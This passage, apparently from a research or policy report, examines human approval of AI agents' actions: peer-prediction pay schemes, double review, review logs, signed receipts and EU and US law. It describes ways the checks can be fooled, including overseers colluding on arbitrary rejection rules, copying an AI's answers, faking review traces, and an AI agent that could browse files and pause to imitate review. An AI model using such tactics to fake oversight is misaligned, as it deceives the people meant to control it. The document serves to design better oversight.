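A developer who supervises their own agent wants the task finished, so they already gain from approving and are unlikely to reject everything. Specialists who share the blame for an accident but not the credit for a working product are more likely to do so. Instead of refusing outright, they can also ask for another document or pass the decision to someone more senior.

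Something similar may already be happening in finance. At meetings in late 2025, British banks and insurers described their risk departments as cautious about AI, in ways that may delay its use. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) lists a shortage of expertise and a wish to fully demonstrate compliance as possible causes. Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. During the debate over audit signatures, American accounting firms similarly warned that partners worried about their own liability would order unnecessary procedures and consultations. The firms had an interest in saying so, but the 4% rise in fees without clearly better audits is consistent with their prediction.

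### Blame without control

A penalty can also fall on someone who had no real chance of preventing the damage. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Valves that should have let in more water were still closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps.

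Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, though it also found systemic problems. Elish agrees that the operators made matters worse, but objects that attention focused on them when others had as much control. These included the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with clogged pipes for weeks and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance.

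The case of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is less clear-cut. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Video showed the driver looking down just before the collision, so inattention played a part. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly.

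An approval prompt can easily create a moral crumple zone. If the screen omits the fact that would reveal a fault, even a careful overseer's catch rate for that fault is zero. This makes the left side of the review condition zero, so no penalty can make review worthwhile. The penalty only moves the loss from the company to the overseer, which gives the company less reason to fix the screen.

An overseer should bear a loss only if they had the time, the information and the power to refuse. This is better than exempting all overseers, which would let off people who had every chance to catch a fault and didn't look. The company can check whether overseers had enough time by dividing the hours worked by the number of requests, and whether they had the power to refuse by counting how often managers overruled or punished people who objected. To test the information, it can show the same prompt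 to several competent colleagues, warn them that something may be wrong and see how many find the fault. If hardly any do, the loss should stay with the company.

### Holding someone answerable for the whole process

In 2026 several bank regulators moved away from relying on a person at every step. In May *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. In June Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that depending on a person to check everything agents do would probably be unrealistic, and that more sophisticated ways of assigning accountability might be necessary.

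The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper with no legal force, describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once their use grows. It accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring, though individuals and firms still "retain ultimate accountability". But it keeps human approval for some purposes, such as health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed, and large payments, which may need two people. It also suggests rewarding overseers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything an agent recommends. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that by October the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person.

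Britain's Senior Managers Regime already assigns such accountability. It makes named individuals responsible for parts of a financial firm's business and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail* (2026) explains. The Mills Review, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in July, considers how well this works as AI takes over more decisions. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists the review's five levels of AI autonomy. At the fourth, "approver", the AI prepares the work and a human signs off on key steps. According to Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, a software company's summary, the regime comes under pressure at this level because "meaningful human control becomes difficult to evidence".

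Making a senior manager answerable solves some of the problems with penalising whoever clicked, because the manager decides how many requests each overseer gets, what the screen shows and how much time a review may take. Luck also matters less when someone is judged over many actions. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 actions would lead to about 40 noticed accidents if overseers ratified everything and about 16 if they reviewed everything. That difference is large enough to judge a manager by without tracing any accident to a particular click.

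The manager can still pass the blame down to the overseers by making each of them sign, or treat a written policy as a reasonable step without checking whether anyone follows it. A customer also can't tell from the name of the executive in charge of payments whether anyone examined a particular payment.

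## Comparing independent reviewers

A customer who wants to know whether anyone examined a particular payment could ask for two people to approve it. If neither sees the other's answer, the company can compare their answers to learn something about how carefully they looked. The company doesn't need to know whether the payment was sound. Often nobody finds out, because a rejected action never runs and an approved one may take years to do harm.

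### Paying for agreement beyond chance

The simplest scheme pays both reviewers whenever their answers match. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are faulty, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of faults and never rejects a sound action. The reviewers agree on every sound action and on 68% of faulty ones (both catch 64% and both miss 4%), so they agree on 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 96.8% of actions overall. But two reviewers who approve everything without checking agree on 100%, so the scheme pays them more than reviewers who check.

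In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a form of peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Their method subtracts the agreement that would have happened anyway. They intended it for work such as students grading each other's assignments, where nobody can check every grade.

Suppose two overseers both judge a database migration. The first also judges an email, and the second a refund. Each gains a point if their answers on the migration match, and loses a point if the first overseer's answer on the email matches the second's answer on the refund. Neither knows beforehand which action can gain them a point and which can lose them one, or who the other overseer is.

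People who always approve gain a point and lose a point every time. Reviewers do better because they agree more often about the same action than about unrelated ones. Each reviewer approves 92% of actions and rejects 8%, so their answers on unrelated actions match with probability 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853. Their average score is 0.968 − 0.853 = 0.115. If p is the share of faulty actions and c is the catch rate, the score is

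2c²p(1 − p)

If a review takes $6 of effort, each point must be worth about $52. When only 1% of actions are faulty, the score falls to about 0.013 and a point must be worth $473. Payments also become erratic, since two careful reviewers would get nothing for 98% of actions and gain or lose $473 on the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that nobody owes money, but average pay would then be about $480 per action. This is another case of the incentive collapse that Yin and colleagues describe.

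*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to questions with more than two answers, such as a risk rating from 1 to 5. With the simpler method, two people could raise their scores on such a scale by always reporting 1 when they think the answer is 1 or 2. The extended method removes this advantage by counting two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In data from 17 online courses, the simpler method's assumptions held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. The extended method needs only two people and three tasks if the organisation already knows which answers tend to occur together. Otherwise, the organisation has to learn this from many tasks.

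### What else makes people agree

The method gives two people higher scores when their answers vary together, whether the cause is a fault in the action or something else. The table gives average scores when 10% of actions are faulty.

| What the two overseers do | Agreement on the same action | Agreement on unrelated actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both review, catching faults independently | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.115 |
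| Both approve everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One reviews, the other approves everything | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Both review, but always miss the same faults | 1 | 0.853 | 0.147 |
| Both copy an AI that catches 89% of faults | 1 | 0.838 | 0.162 |
| Both reject requests whose number ends in 7 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.180 |

Reviewers who secretly agree to reject every request ending in 7 earn more than honest ones. Hiding who is paired with whom makes such deals harder, but a small team could still adopt the rule together. Reviewers could also arrive at a shared rule without any deal, for instance by rejecting requests that look long or contain the word "delete".

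Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is general. If people can see a cue that takes little effort to judge, such as an essay's length, no scheme can guarantee that honest effort earns the highest reward using only their reports and no advance knowledge of how their judgements relate. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and show that their method still works if careful judgements produce a higher score than any cue could. An organisation would struggle to confirm this for every cue its staff might notice.

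A high score is poor evidence of competence, as the row for shared blind spots shows. If neither overseer knows that the monthly invoices depend on a certain column, both will approve deleting it. The second review then catches nothing the first missed, yet the pair scores higher than two people whose knowledge differs. Peer prediction also assumes overseers care only about payment and effort, but a developer with a deadline wants the action approved.

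Copying an AI is probably the most practical way to cheat, since two overseers can do it without speaking to each other. Using different AI models doesn't solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

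Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models choosing the better of two responses. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, their three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Strong models shared far fewer errors with weaker open models than with each other.

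Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the organisation get its own answers from an AI model, then compare people's answers only across tasks on which the model gave the same answer. Someone who copies a similar model will then score close to zero, because the comparison already accounts for the model's answers.

They tested this on real human ratings of offensive comments and chatbot responses, replacing some of the people with simulated cheats. On the chatbot data, an honest worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under Shnayder and colleagues' method. But the remedy worked less well when the cheats used a different model from the organisation's. The models were also old, such as GPT-4, and the tasks were matters of opinion, with human judgement as the standard.

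Approvals are harder because reviewers have to know something the AI doesn't. If the AI catches 89% of faults without false alarms, reviewers can score only on the remaining 11%. Their average score falls from 0.115 to about 0.014, even if they catch 80% of what the AI missed. If they caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, their score would be practically zero.

### When each signer relies on the other

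Many companies require two people to sign off on a risky action but don't compare their answers. This can make review less likely, because each signer may count on the other to check the action.

Suppose 1% of actions are faulty, a review takes $6 of effort and catches 80% of faults, and each signer loses $1,000 if a faulty action gets through. A person approving alone saves an average of 0.01 × 0.80 × $1,000 = $8 by reviewing, which is more than the $6 of effort. If another signer is certain to review, a second review can catch only faults the first one missed, so it saves an average of 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.80 × $1,000 = $1.60, which is less than the effort it takes.

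If neither signer knows what the other will do and both behave alike, the stable outcome is for each to review about 31% of the time. Each then catches 25% of faults, and together they catch 1 − 0.75² = 44%, down from the 80% the company caught with one approver. Hiding each signer's answer from the other doesn't prevent this, because knowing that someone else will also look is enough to tempt each signer to skip the review.

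Hao Li's *A Theory of Conservatism* (2001) studies a related problem, in which committee members want the same outcome but each must put in the effort to gather their own evidence, so they gather too little. Li showed that the committee can benefit from committing in advance to a stricter standard of proof than it would choose after seeing the evidence, because this gives members more reason to gather evidence. A company could similarly block risky commands unless both signers supply strong evidence that the commands are safe. It would sometimes have to block a command that both signers rightly considered safe, and a manager with a deadline would be tempted to make an exception.

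The company can also give each signer a separate reason to review. It could plant errors and score each person's answers individually, so that a careless signer gets no credit for a colleague's diligence.

### Blind and visible second reviews

A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's answer and notes can save time by concentrating on what the notes leave out and skipping any action the first reviewer rejected. But they may anchor on the first answer, and a lazy reviewer can repeat it. In a blind review, neither reviewer sees the other's answer until both have committed to one. They can work at the same time, so the command waits only for the slower reviewer, but the company pays for two full reviews.

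*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading at digital screening mammography* (Klompenhouwer et al., 2015) directly compares independent and non-independent review, using about 87,000 mammograms from breast cancer screening in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first's decision only in alternate months. If the two disagreed, the woman was referred for further tests.

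Screening detected 83% of cancers in the blind months and 76% in the others. False alarms were more common in the blind months, at 2.6% of screenings compared with 2.2%. Blind reading also found more cancers per 1,000 screenings, but that difference could have been due to chance. The study can't separate anchoring from reduced effort, since either would make the second radiologist agree too readily.

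Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) received an independent one. In about 93% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could have influenced the second.

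Compulsory double checks made no significant difference to the number of errors. When double checks were optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, although those nurses may have been more careful anyway. With only 36 independent checks, the study provides little evidence of how well such checks work, but it does show how easily a required second check can become a confirmation of the first.

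A company can test whether its second signers defer to the first signer by hiding the first answer on a random sample of requests. If they are noticeably more likely to reject an action the first signer approved when that approval is hidden, they have probably been deferring to it. The company can then hide each signer's answer from the other until both have submitted one, and let them discuss any disagreement before the command runs.

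### When an occasional expert is cheaper

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method has a weakness even if nobody cheats. If everyone else approves everything, the only person who actually reviews the actions scores zero, so a lazy team has no reason to change. They prove that even a small chance of being compared with a trusted reviewer gives that person a positive score, but the payment for that score must also cover the effort of reviewing. If an expert as accurate as the other reviewers takes part in one comparison in 50, and 10% of actions are faulty, a point must be worth about $2,600 instead of $52. Once everyone is reviewing, the company would pay each reviewer an average of $300 per action.

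Gao and colleagues suggest scoring overseers only against the expert. The company does this on a random sample of actions and pays a flat amount for the rest. A point still has to be worth $2,600, but overseers can earn points on only one action in 50, so the average reward is $6 per action on top of the flat pay. They prove that, for every suitable peer-prediction method they knew of, this scheme needs no more expert checks than combining that method with expert checks. This is because an overseer's pay no longer depends on what colleagues do, so the company doesn't have to persuade anyone to break with a lazy group. They report that a similar system, with teaching assistants as the experts, worked well in a large university class over three years.

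If an expert opinion costs $60, having an expert check one action in 50 adds $1.20 per action, while a second ordinary review of every action adds $6. The expert is the cheaper way to keep the first overseer working, but a second reviewer also catches faults that the first one missed. If the two work independently and 1% of actions are faulty, the second review catches an extra 0.16 faults per 100 actions, which is worth $6 per action if a missed fault does more than $3,750 of damage on average. Changes to live customer accounts may justify two full reviews, while occasional expert checks are enough for routine work.

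Random expert checks are still a weak incentive when faults are rare. If 1% of actions were faulty, a point would have to be worth nearly $24,000. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies contracts in which the buyer of a service sees a cheap first signal, then decides whether to pay for a second opinion. Someone buying AI-written code, for example, can test at almost no cost whether it compiles, then pay a programmer to inspect it only if the result makes that worthwhile. A company could likewise send the expert the commands that an automated check flags as suspicious, since these are more often faulty, along with a few random ones so that overseers can't predict which approvals will go unchecked.

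Sometimes even a well-chosen inspection isn't worth its price. In one of Garbuz and colleagues' examples, careful work costs the worker 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first signal gives no information about which the worker did, and an inspection costs 1. The buyer has to pay 1 for the work and 1 to verify it, which together equal the full value of the work.

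## Records of the review and what the law accepts as proof

Recording an overseer's work takes far less effort than inspecting it. The software that shows a developer a proposed command can also log how long the request stayed open, which files the developer looked at and whether they changed anything. Catch rates and agreement scores describe a person's habits, but this log describes one particular approval, which is usually what a court or a customer who lost money asks about.

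### What each trace can rule out

These traces are better evidence of ratification than of review. A developer who approves a 400-line change two seconds after it first appears can't have read it, unless they read it somewhere the log doesn't cover. If they approve it after forty minutes, they may have studied every line or been away from their desk.

| Trace | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | How a ratifier can produce it |
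|---|---|---|---|
| Time before approving | That someone read a long change in two seconds | Whether they were looking at the screen | Leave the request open and do other work |
| Evidence opened | That they relied on a file they never opened | Whether they read or understood it | Click every link |
| Questions asked | Very little, because a clear request may need none | Whether the answer affected the decision | Paste in the same question each time |
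| Edits made | That they only clicked "approve" | Whether they examined the rest | Rename a variable |
| Rejections over months | Careful review, if they never reject anything and many requests are faulty | Whether they reject the right requests | Reject a few at random |

The minimum time for a review depends on the action. A company can measure it by planting errors in changes of different lengths, giving them to competent reviewers, and finding how fast the reviewers can work while still catching most of the errors. It can then ask about approvals that took much less time.

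A log of which evidence the reviewer opened is most useful when one document contains the decisive fact. Before Grigorev let his agent delete his course platform, such a log could have shown that nobody had opened Terraform's list of what the command would destroy. The software could also have refused to run the command until someone opened the list, though a person in a hurry could open it without reading it.

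Questions and edits are better evidence of a review when they address details of the action. Suppose a developer asks whether the monthly invoice job still reads a column, opens that job's code and then changes the command to keep the column. That sequence is hard to explain unless the developer reviewed the command. But most sound commands need no edits, so a record with no questions or edits proves little about whether a review took place.

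### When people know the measure

All these traces become less informative once people's jobs depend on them. Suppose half of a company's approvals follow a review and the rest are ratifications. At first nobody knows about the log, and 70% of ratifications are faster than the minimum time, compared with 2% of reviewed approvals. An approval faster than the minimum then has a 97% chance of being a ratification, and a slower one has a 23% chance.

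The company then announces that it will discipline people for approving too fast. Ratifiers learn to wait, and only 5% of their approvals now take less than the minimum time. An approval that takes longer has a 49% chance of being a ratification, so for nearly all approvals the log adds little to what the company would know without it.

A minimum review time also burdens careful people. If the company sets it at one minute per request, a developer who answers 50 requests a day and needs 20 seconds for each will spend 33 minutes a day waiting. Targets for the other traces also waste work. A ratifier who rejects a few commands at random to look careful catches hardly any faults and makes the agent redo sound work. Someone who makes a pointless edit to look busy may introduce a new fault.

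An AI agent that can operate a browser could open the files, scroll through them and pause for a believable time. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a news report from September that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for handing the grading to AI.

A company could record reviewers' keystrokes, webcam video or eye movements. These records are harder to fake, but they reveal who reads slowly, who is unwell and who takes long breaks. Even a record of eye movements can't show what someone understood. Employees may reasonably object, and good reviewers can find work elsewhere. In Europe, data protection law applies to such records because they describe identifiable people.

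A less intrusive log records only what happened to the request, and the company deletes the details after a set period. The company can use unusual entries to choose which approvals to ask about, without setting targets for what the log records. If a developer approved a long change in two seconds, someone would ask about it, and the developer might have a good explanation. People will still learn to avoid the questions if the consequences are serious, so the company should also ask about some approvals chosen at random.

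### Records that exposed ratification

Records can be damning when nobody expected outsiders to see them. In March 2023, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the health insurer Cigna picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis on Cigna's lists, and that the company's doctors signed off on the denials. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

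At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours in total, so few of them could have had a long review. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on two-minute reviews and none on the remaining claims, they could have reviewed only 3,000 claims, or 1%.

Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Many of the denials may have been correct, since comparing a code with a list requires little medical judgment. But a patient who believed a doctor had considered their claim was almost certainly wrong. They could not have found out, because Cigna held the records.

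The evidence from software development is less clear. Voss's *The Merge Is the Signature* describes research, presented at a 2024 software maintenance conference, on code reviews in five large projects. Reviewers approved 64.7% of proposed changes without writing a comment. This figure can't be taken as the rate of ratification, because a reviewer can read a sound change carefully and have nothing to add. But reviews without comments showed signs of perfunctory approval, which researchers call the "LGTM smell" (short for "looks good to me"), about three and a half times as often as reviews with comments.

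Programmers also added more code after approvals without comments than after approvals with them. Where they added code, the approval in the project's history applies to an earlier version. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) gives a more direct example of ratification, in which senior developers accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process".

In some projects, a rule can also merge a change that nobody has looked at, and Voss points out that the history may then look the same as it would after a careful review. Labelling automatic approvals as automatic would fix this with almost no effort. Claude Code's exported log already shows whether a "Yes" came from a person or a rule.

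### Signing the exact action

A company that keeps its own log can alter it after an accident. The log also may not show exactly which version of an action someone approved. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a signed receipt to address both problems. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It comes from the company EMILIA Protocol, and in August 2026 it was still an individual submission that the task force had not endorsed.

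Suppose an agent proposes to send $2.4 million to a supplier. The receipt takes shape in five steps:

1. Software writes the proposal as a structured record, with the amount, the destination account, the agent that made the request and the policy that requires approval.
2. It calculates a hash of that record, a short code that in practice comes out differently if anyone changes a single character.
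3. It puts the hash into a second record, together with the exact version of the policy, the approver's identifier, the organisation that will rely on the approval, a random number and an expiry time.
4. The approver unlocks a private key on their own device with a fingerprint or PIN, and uses it to sign the hash of the second record. The company that runs the approval service never holds this key.
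5. The payment system checks the signature and marks the authorisation as used, so that nobody can use it there twice. The receipt then goes into a log that makes later tampering detectable.

The signature ties one approver's key to one payment, under one version of the policy, for a limited time. It can't authorise a different amount or account, and code edited after approval no longer matches the hash. The approver also signs any refusal. A court can check a receipt years later without trusting the company's database.

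But the receipt shows only that a particular key was used to sign. The organisation's own directory links the key to a person, and a dishonest administrator could register a key under someone else's name. The approver may also see one action on the screen while signing another, which Schrock calls the gravest risk in the protocol. The software must therefore generate the display from the same record that it hashes. For the largest payments, a separate system should also show the amount and recipient on another device. An optional extension records what the approver's device was supposed to show, but this does not prove that the text appeared on the screen or that anyone understood it.

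A person who has read nothing can produce a valid receipt with the same fingerprint as a careful reviewer's. Checking the signature, like requiring a bare click, therefore gives nobody a reason to review. Schrock states that a receipt does not establish comprehension.

Receipts can help indirectly if the approver stands to lose something when an approved action does harm. In the earlier example, the company traced half of the harm it noticed to the right approval, and the penalty had to reach $8,333 before a $10 review was worthwhile. If receipts let the company trace all of it, a penalty of $4,167 would be enough.

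Schrock also warns against using receipts for routine approvals, because people who sign too often stop reading. The draft recommends reserving them for rare, high-risk actions and monitoring how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. If nobody refuses, either an earlier check has removed every bad request or the approval is a formality. The draft also suggests drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display does not match the action. These drills are a kind of planted error and provide evidence of whether approvers are reading, which a signature does not.

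### What European law asks for

The main laws on human review cover decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, or AI systems that legislators regard as high-risk. A database migration usually falls outside them, so the company in the billing example has to choose its own standard of proof.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally to start in August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune, who also complains that nobody explains exactly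 how to meet the requirement or enforce it.

The Act mostly concerns whether people are able to oversee a system. A company could record its overseers' training, document the button that stops the system and keep the required automatic logs, even while the overseers approve everything. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a crowd. In most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The logs must identify both people, but this doesn't show that either of them compared the faces.

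Data protection law depends more on what happened in a particular case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every output, so European regulators' guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful, not token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

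The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions. The court found that their limited involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, so the decisions counted as automated.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for using fully automated decisions to block drivers and failing to tell them about the automation. The case began with a complaint involving 171 drivers in France. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber is appealing and says people are involved in these decisions today.

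Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, suggests that companies check whether reviewers know why the system flagged a person, have time to disagree with it, and reach a different outcome often enough to show that they can. The last test would probably have exposed the kind of review that the Amsterdam court rejected. But a company could pass it by having reviewers overturn a few unimportant cases each month.

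### Colorado's presumption

Colorado goes further by making employers prove that a human review was real. Its new law on automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier one that never took effect. California's rules start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to the law firm Littler, an employer can avoid California's rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

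Colorado's attorney general adopted the detailed rules in November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text. If an employer looks at an AI system's score, ranking or recommendation about a job applicant before or during the decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision. The employer must then comply with the law unless it can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided.

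The evidence can include the following:

- The person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority and the expertise to carry out their own review.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the AI's output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer whose manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

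The attorney general's first proposal, in August, offered two possible standards that differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), given how companies use such tools today, one of the standards would have made it easier to argue that the law did not cover a tool.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that some requirements in the drafts were unworkable and that the state had not calculated their cost. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who also criticised the drafts and asked for records of what human reviewers had actually considered.

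The rules may have little effect at first. Staney reports that they are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order also suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, so an employer that fails to rebut it has not necessarily treated anyone unfairly.

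### Whether a ratifier could produce the same file

An organisation that wanted to satisfy each standard would keep somewhat different records, but someone who never reviewed anything could produce most of them.

| Standard | What the organisation would record | How a ratifier could fill the file |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Training, authority, override controls and automatic logs | Attend the training, then approve everything |
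| GDPR | The data available to the reviewer, their power to change decisions and how often they did | Open the data and overturn a few minor cases |
| California's rules | The reviewer's grasp of the output, their analysis and their authority | Have a language model write the analysis |
| Colorado's rules | Interview notes, time available, authority, expertise and decisions that went against the AI | Write notes that fit the score and sometimes pass over a high scorer |

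Much of this evidence concerns whether someone could have reviewed a case. It is still worth recording because it can show that review was impossible. If a manager had four hours for 240 applications, the file shows that they averaged no more than a minute on each. But a record that a manager had all day doesn't prove that they spent it reviewing applications.

Colorado's requirement for an independent analysis of other information is the hardest to fake, at least when that information comes from someone outside the company. An applicant can confirm that an interview took place, and the interviewer's notes should contain answers that are not in the application. The manager may still have followed the AI's score after the interview. Decisions against the AI are weaker evidence, because a manager can create them by occasionally choosing the second name on the list, and a careful manager may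 make few of them if the system is nearly always right.

The presumption also affects which records companies keep. If a rejected applicant had to prove that nobody reviewed their application, they would need records that only the employer holds, and an employer that ratified the AI's decisions without review would have good reason to keep none. Under Colorado's rules, missing evidence counts against the employer. Employers whose managers do review applications can usually show some evidence of it, so an employer with nothing to show looks like one that ratifies. But an employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the law's duties altogether, so it benefits from a convincing file whether or not the review was real.

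A regulator could reduce that temptation by asking for records whose contents the company does not control. For example, it could choose past decisions at random, ask for the original logs, and interview the people who made the decisions. It could also ask how often reviewers caught planted errors, and how well people who had never seen a case could complete its paperwork.

Applicants may learn much less. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required companies to describe the role of any human reviewers when they told someone about an unfavourable decision. Its sample notice for a student who received only a partial scholarship included the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". A school could send the same notice whether the reviewer had studied the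 student's finances for an hour or clicked "approve" after 1.2 seconds.

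## What real review costs and where to spend it

A school that spends an hour reviewing a student's finances has to pay for that hour, but it could send the same notice for almost nothing by clicking "approve". Few organisations can afford to carefully review everything their AI agents propose, so they have to choose which actions deserve a review and how much to spend on showing that the review took place.

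### The price of a day's work

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions a day. A review takes six minutes, and an overseer's time costs $60 an hour, so each review costs $6. Reviewing everything would take 100 hours and $6,000 a day, or the full-time work of 12 or 13 people. Reviewing 40 selected actions takes four hours and $240. The company can then add some evidence that the reviews are real:

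| Item | Minutes of staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 40 selected actions | 240 | $240 |
| Two planted errors, six minutes each | 12 | $12 |
| A one-minute prediction on each of the 40 actions | 40 | $40 |
| Ten minutes of live questions on two approvals, with two people present | 40 | $40 |
| Total | 332 | $332 |

All the inputs are assumptions. The total also leaves out the cost of making the planted errors and the half hour a questioner may need to study each action beforehand, which would bring it to $392.

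The cost depends mostly on the number and length of reviews. Selecting 80 actions instead of 40 raises the total to $612, and doubling the length of a review raises it to $584. Doubling the number of planted errors raises it only to $344, so a company would save little by planting fewer errors.

The value of the reviews depends mainly on how well the company selects the 40 actions. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily actions are faulty and a review catches 60% of faults. Reviewing everything catches six faults a day at $1,000 each. Reviewing 40 actions chosen at random also costs $1,000 per fault caught, and finds only about one fault every four days. But if the 40 selected actions include eight of the ten faults, overseers catch 4.8 a day at about $69 each, including the cost of the planted errors, predictions and questions. Reviewing everything would then catch 1.2 more faults a day for an extra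 $5,668, or about $4,700 each, which is worth paying only if a missed fault does more damage than that.

### What the overseer has to lose

The company's $332 is wasted if the overseers ratify the 40 actions, so they need a reason to review. The two live questionings cover 5% of the day's approvals. Suppose, as before, that reviewers pass the questions 90% of the time and ratifiers 20%, a gap of 70 percentage points. If answering takes both groups equal effort, the review condition requires a difference between passing and failing of

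V = 6 / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ $171

Now suppose the company asks no questions and instead penalises overseers when an approved action does damage. The penalty reaches a ratifier on one approval in 2,000, and reviewing would avoid it 70% of the time. It then has to be

V = 6 / (0.0005 × 0.70) ≈ $17,143

The penalty is 100 times as large because the company imposes it a hundredth as often. A company could deduct $171 from a bonus, but few employees would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them $17,143.

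Careful overseers also lose some money under either scheme. They lose an average of 86 cents per approval ($34 over a day of 40 approvals) from failing questions, and $2.57 per approval ($103 a day) from damage they failed to prevent. The company would probably have to raise their pay by that amount.

### Attention as a limited budget

A company can run out of reviewers' attention before it runs out of money. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

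Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when an approval system keeps drawing on the same person's attention. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews, their reliability is

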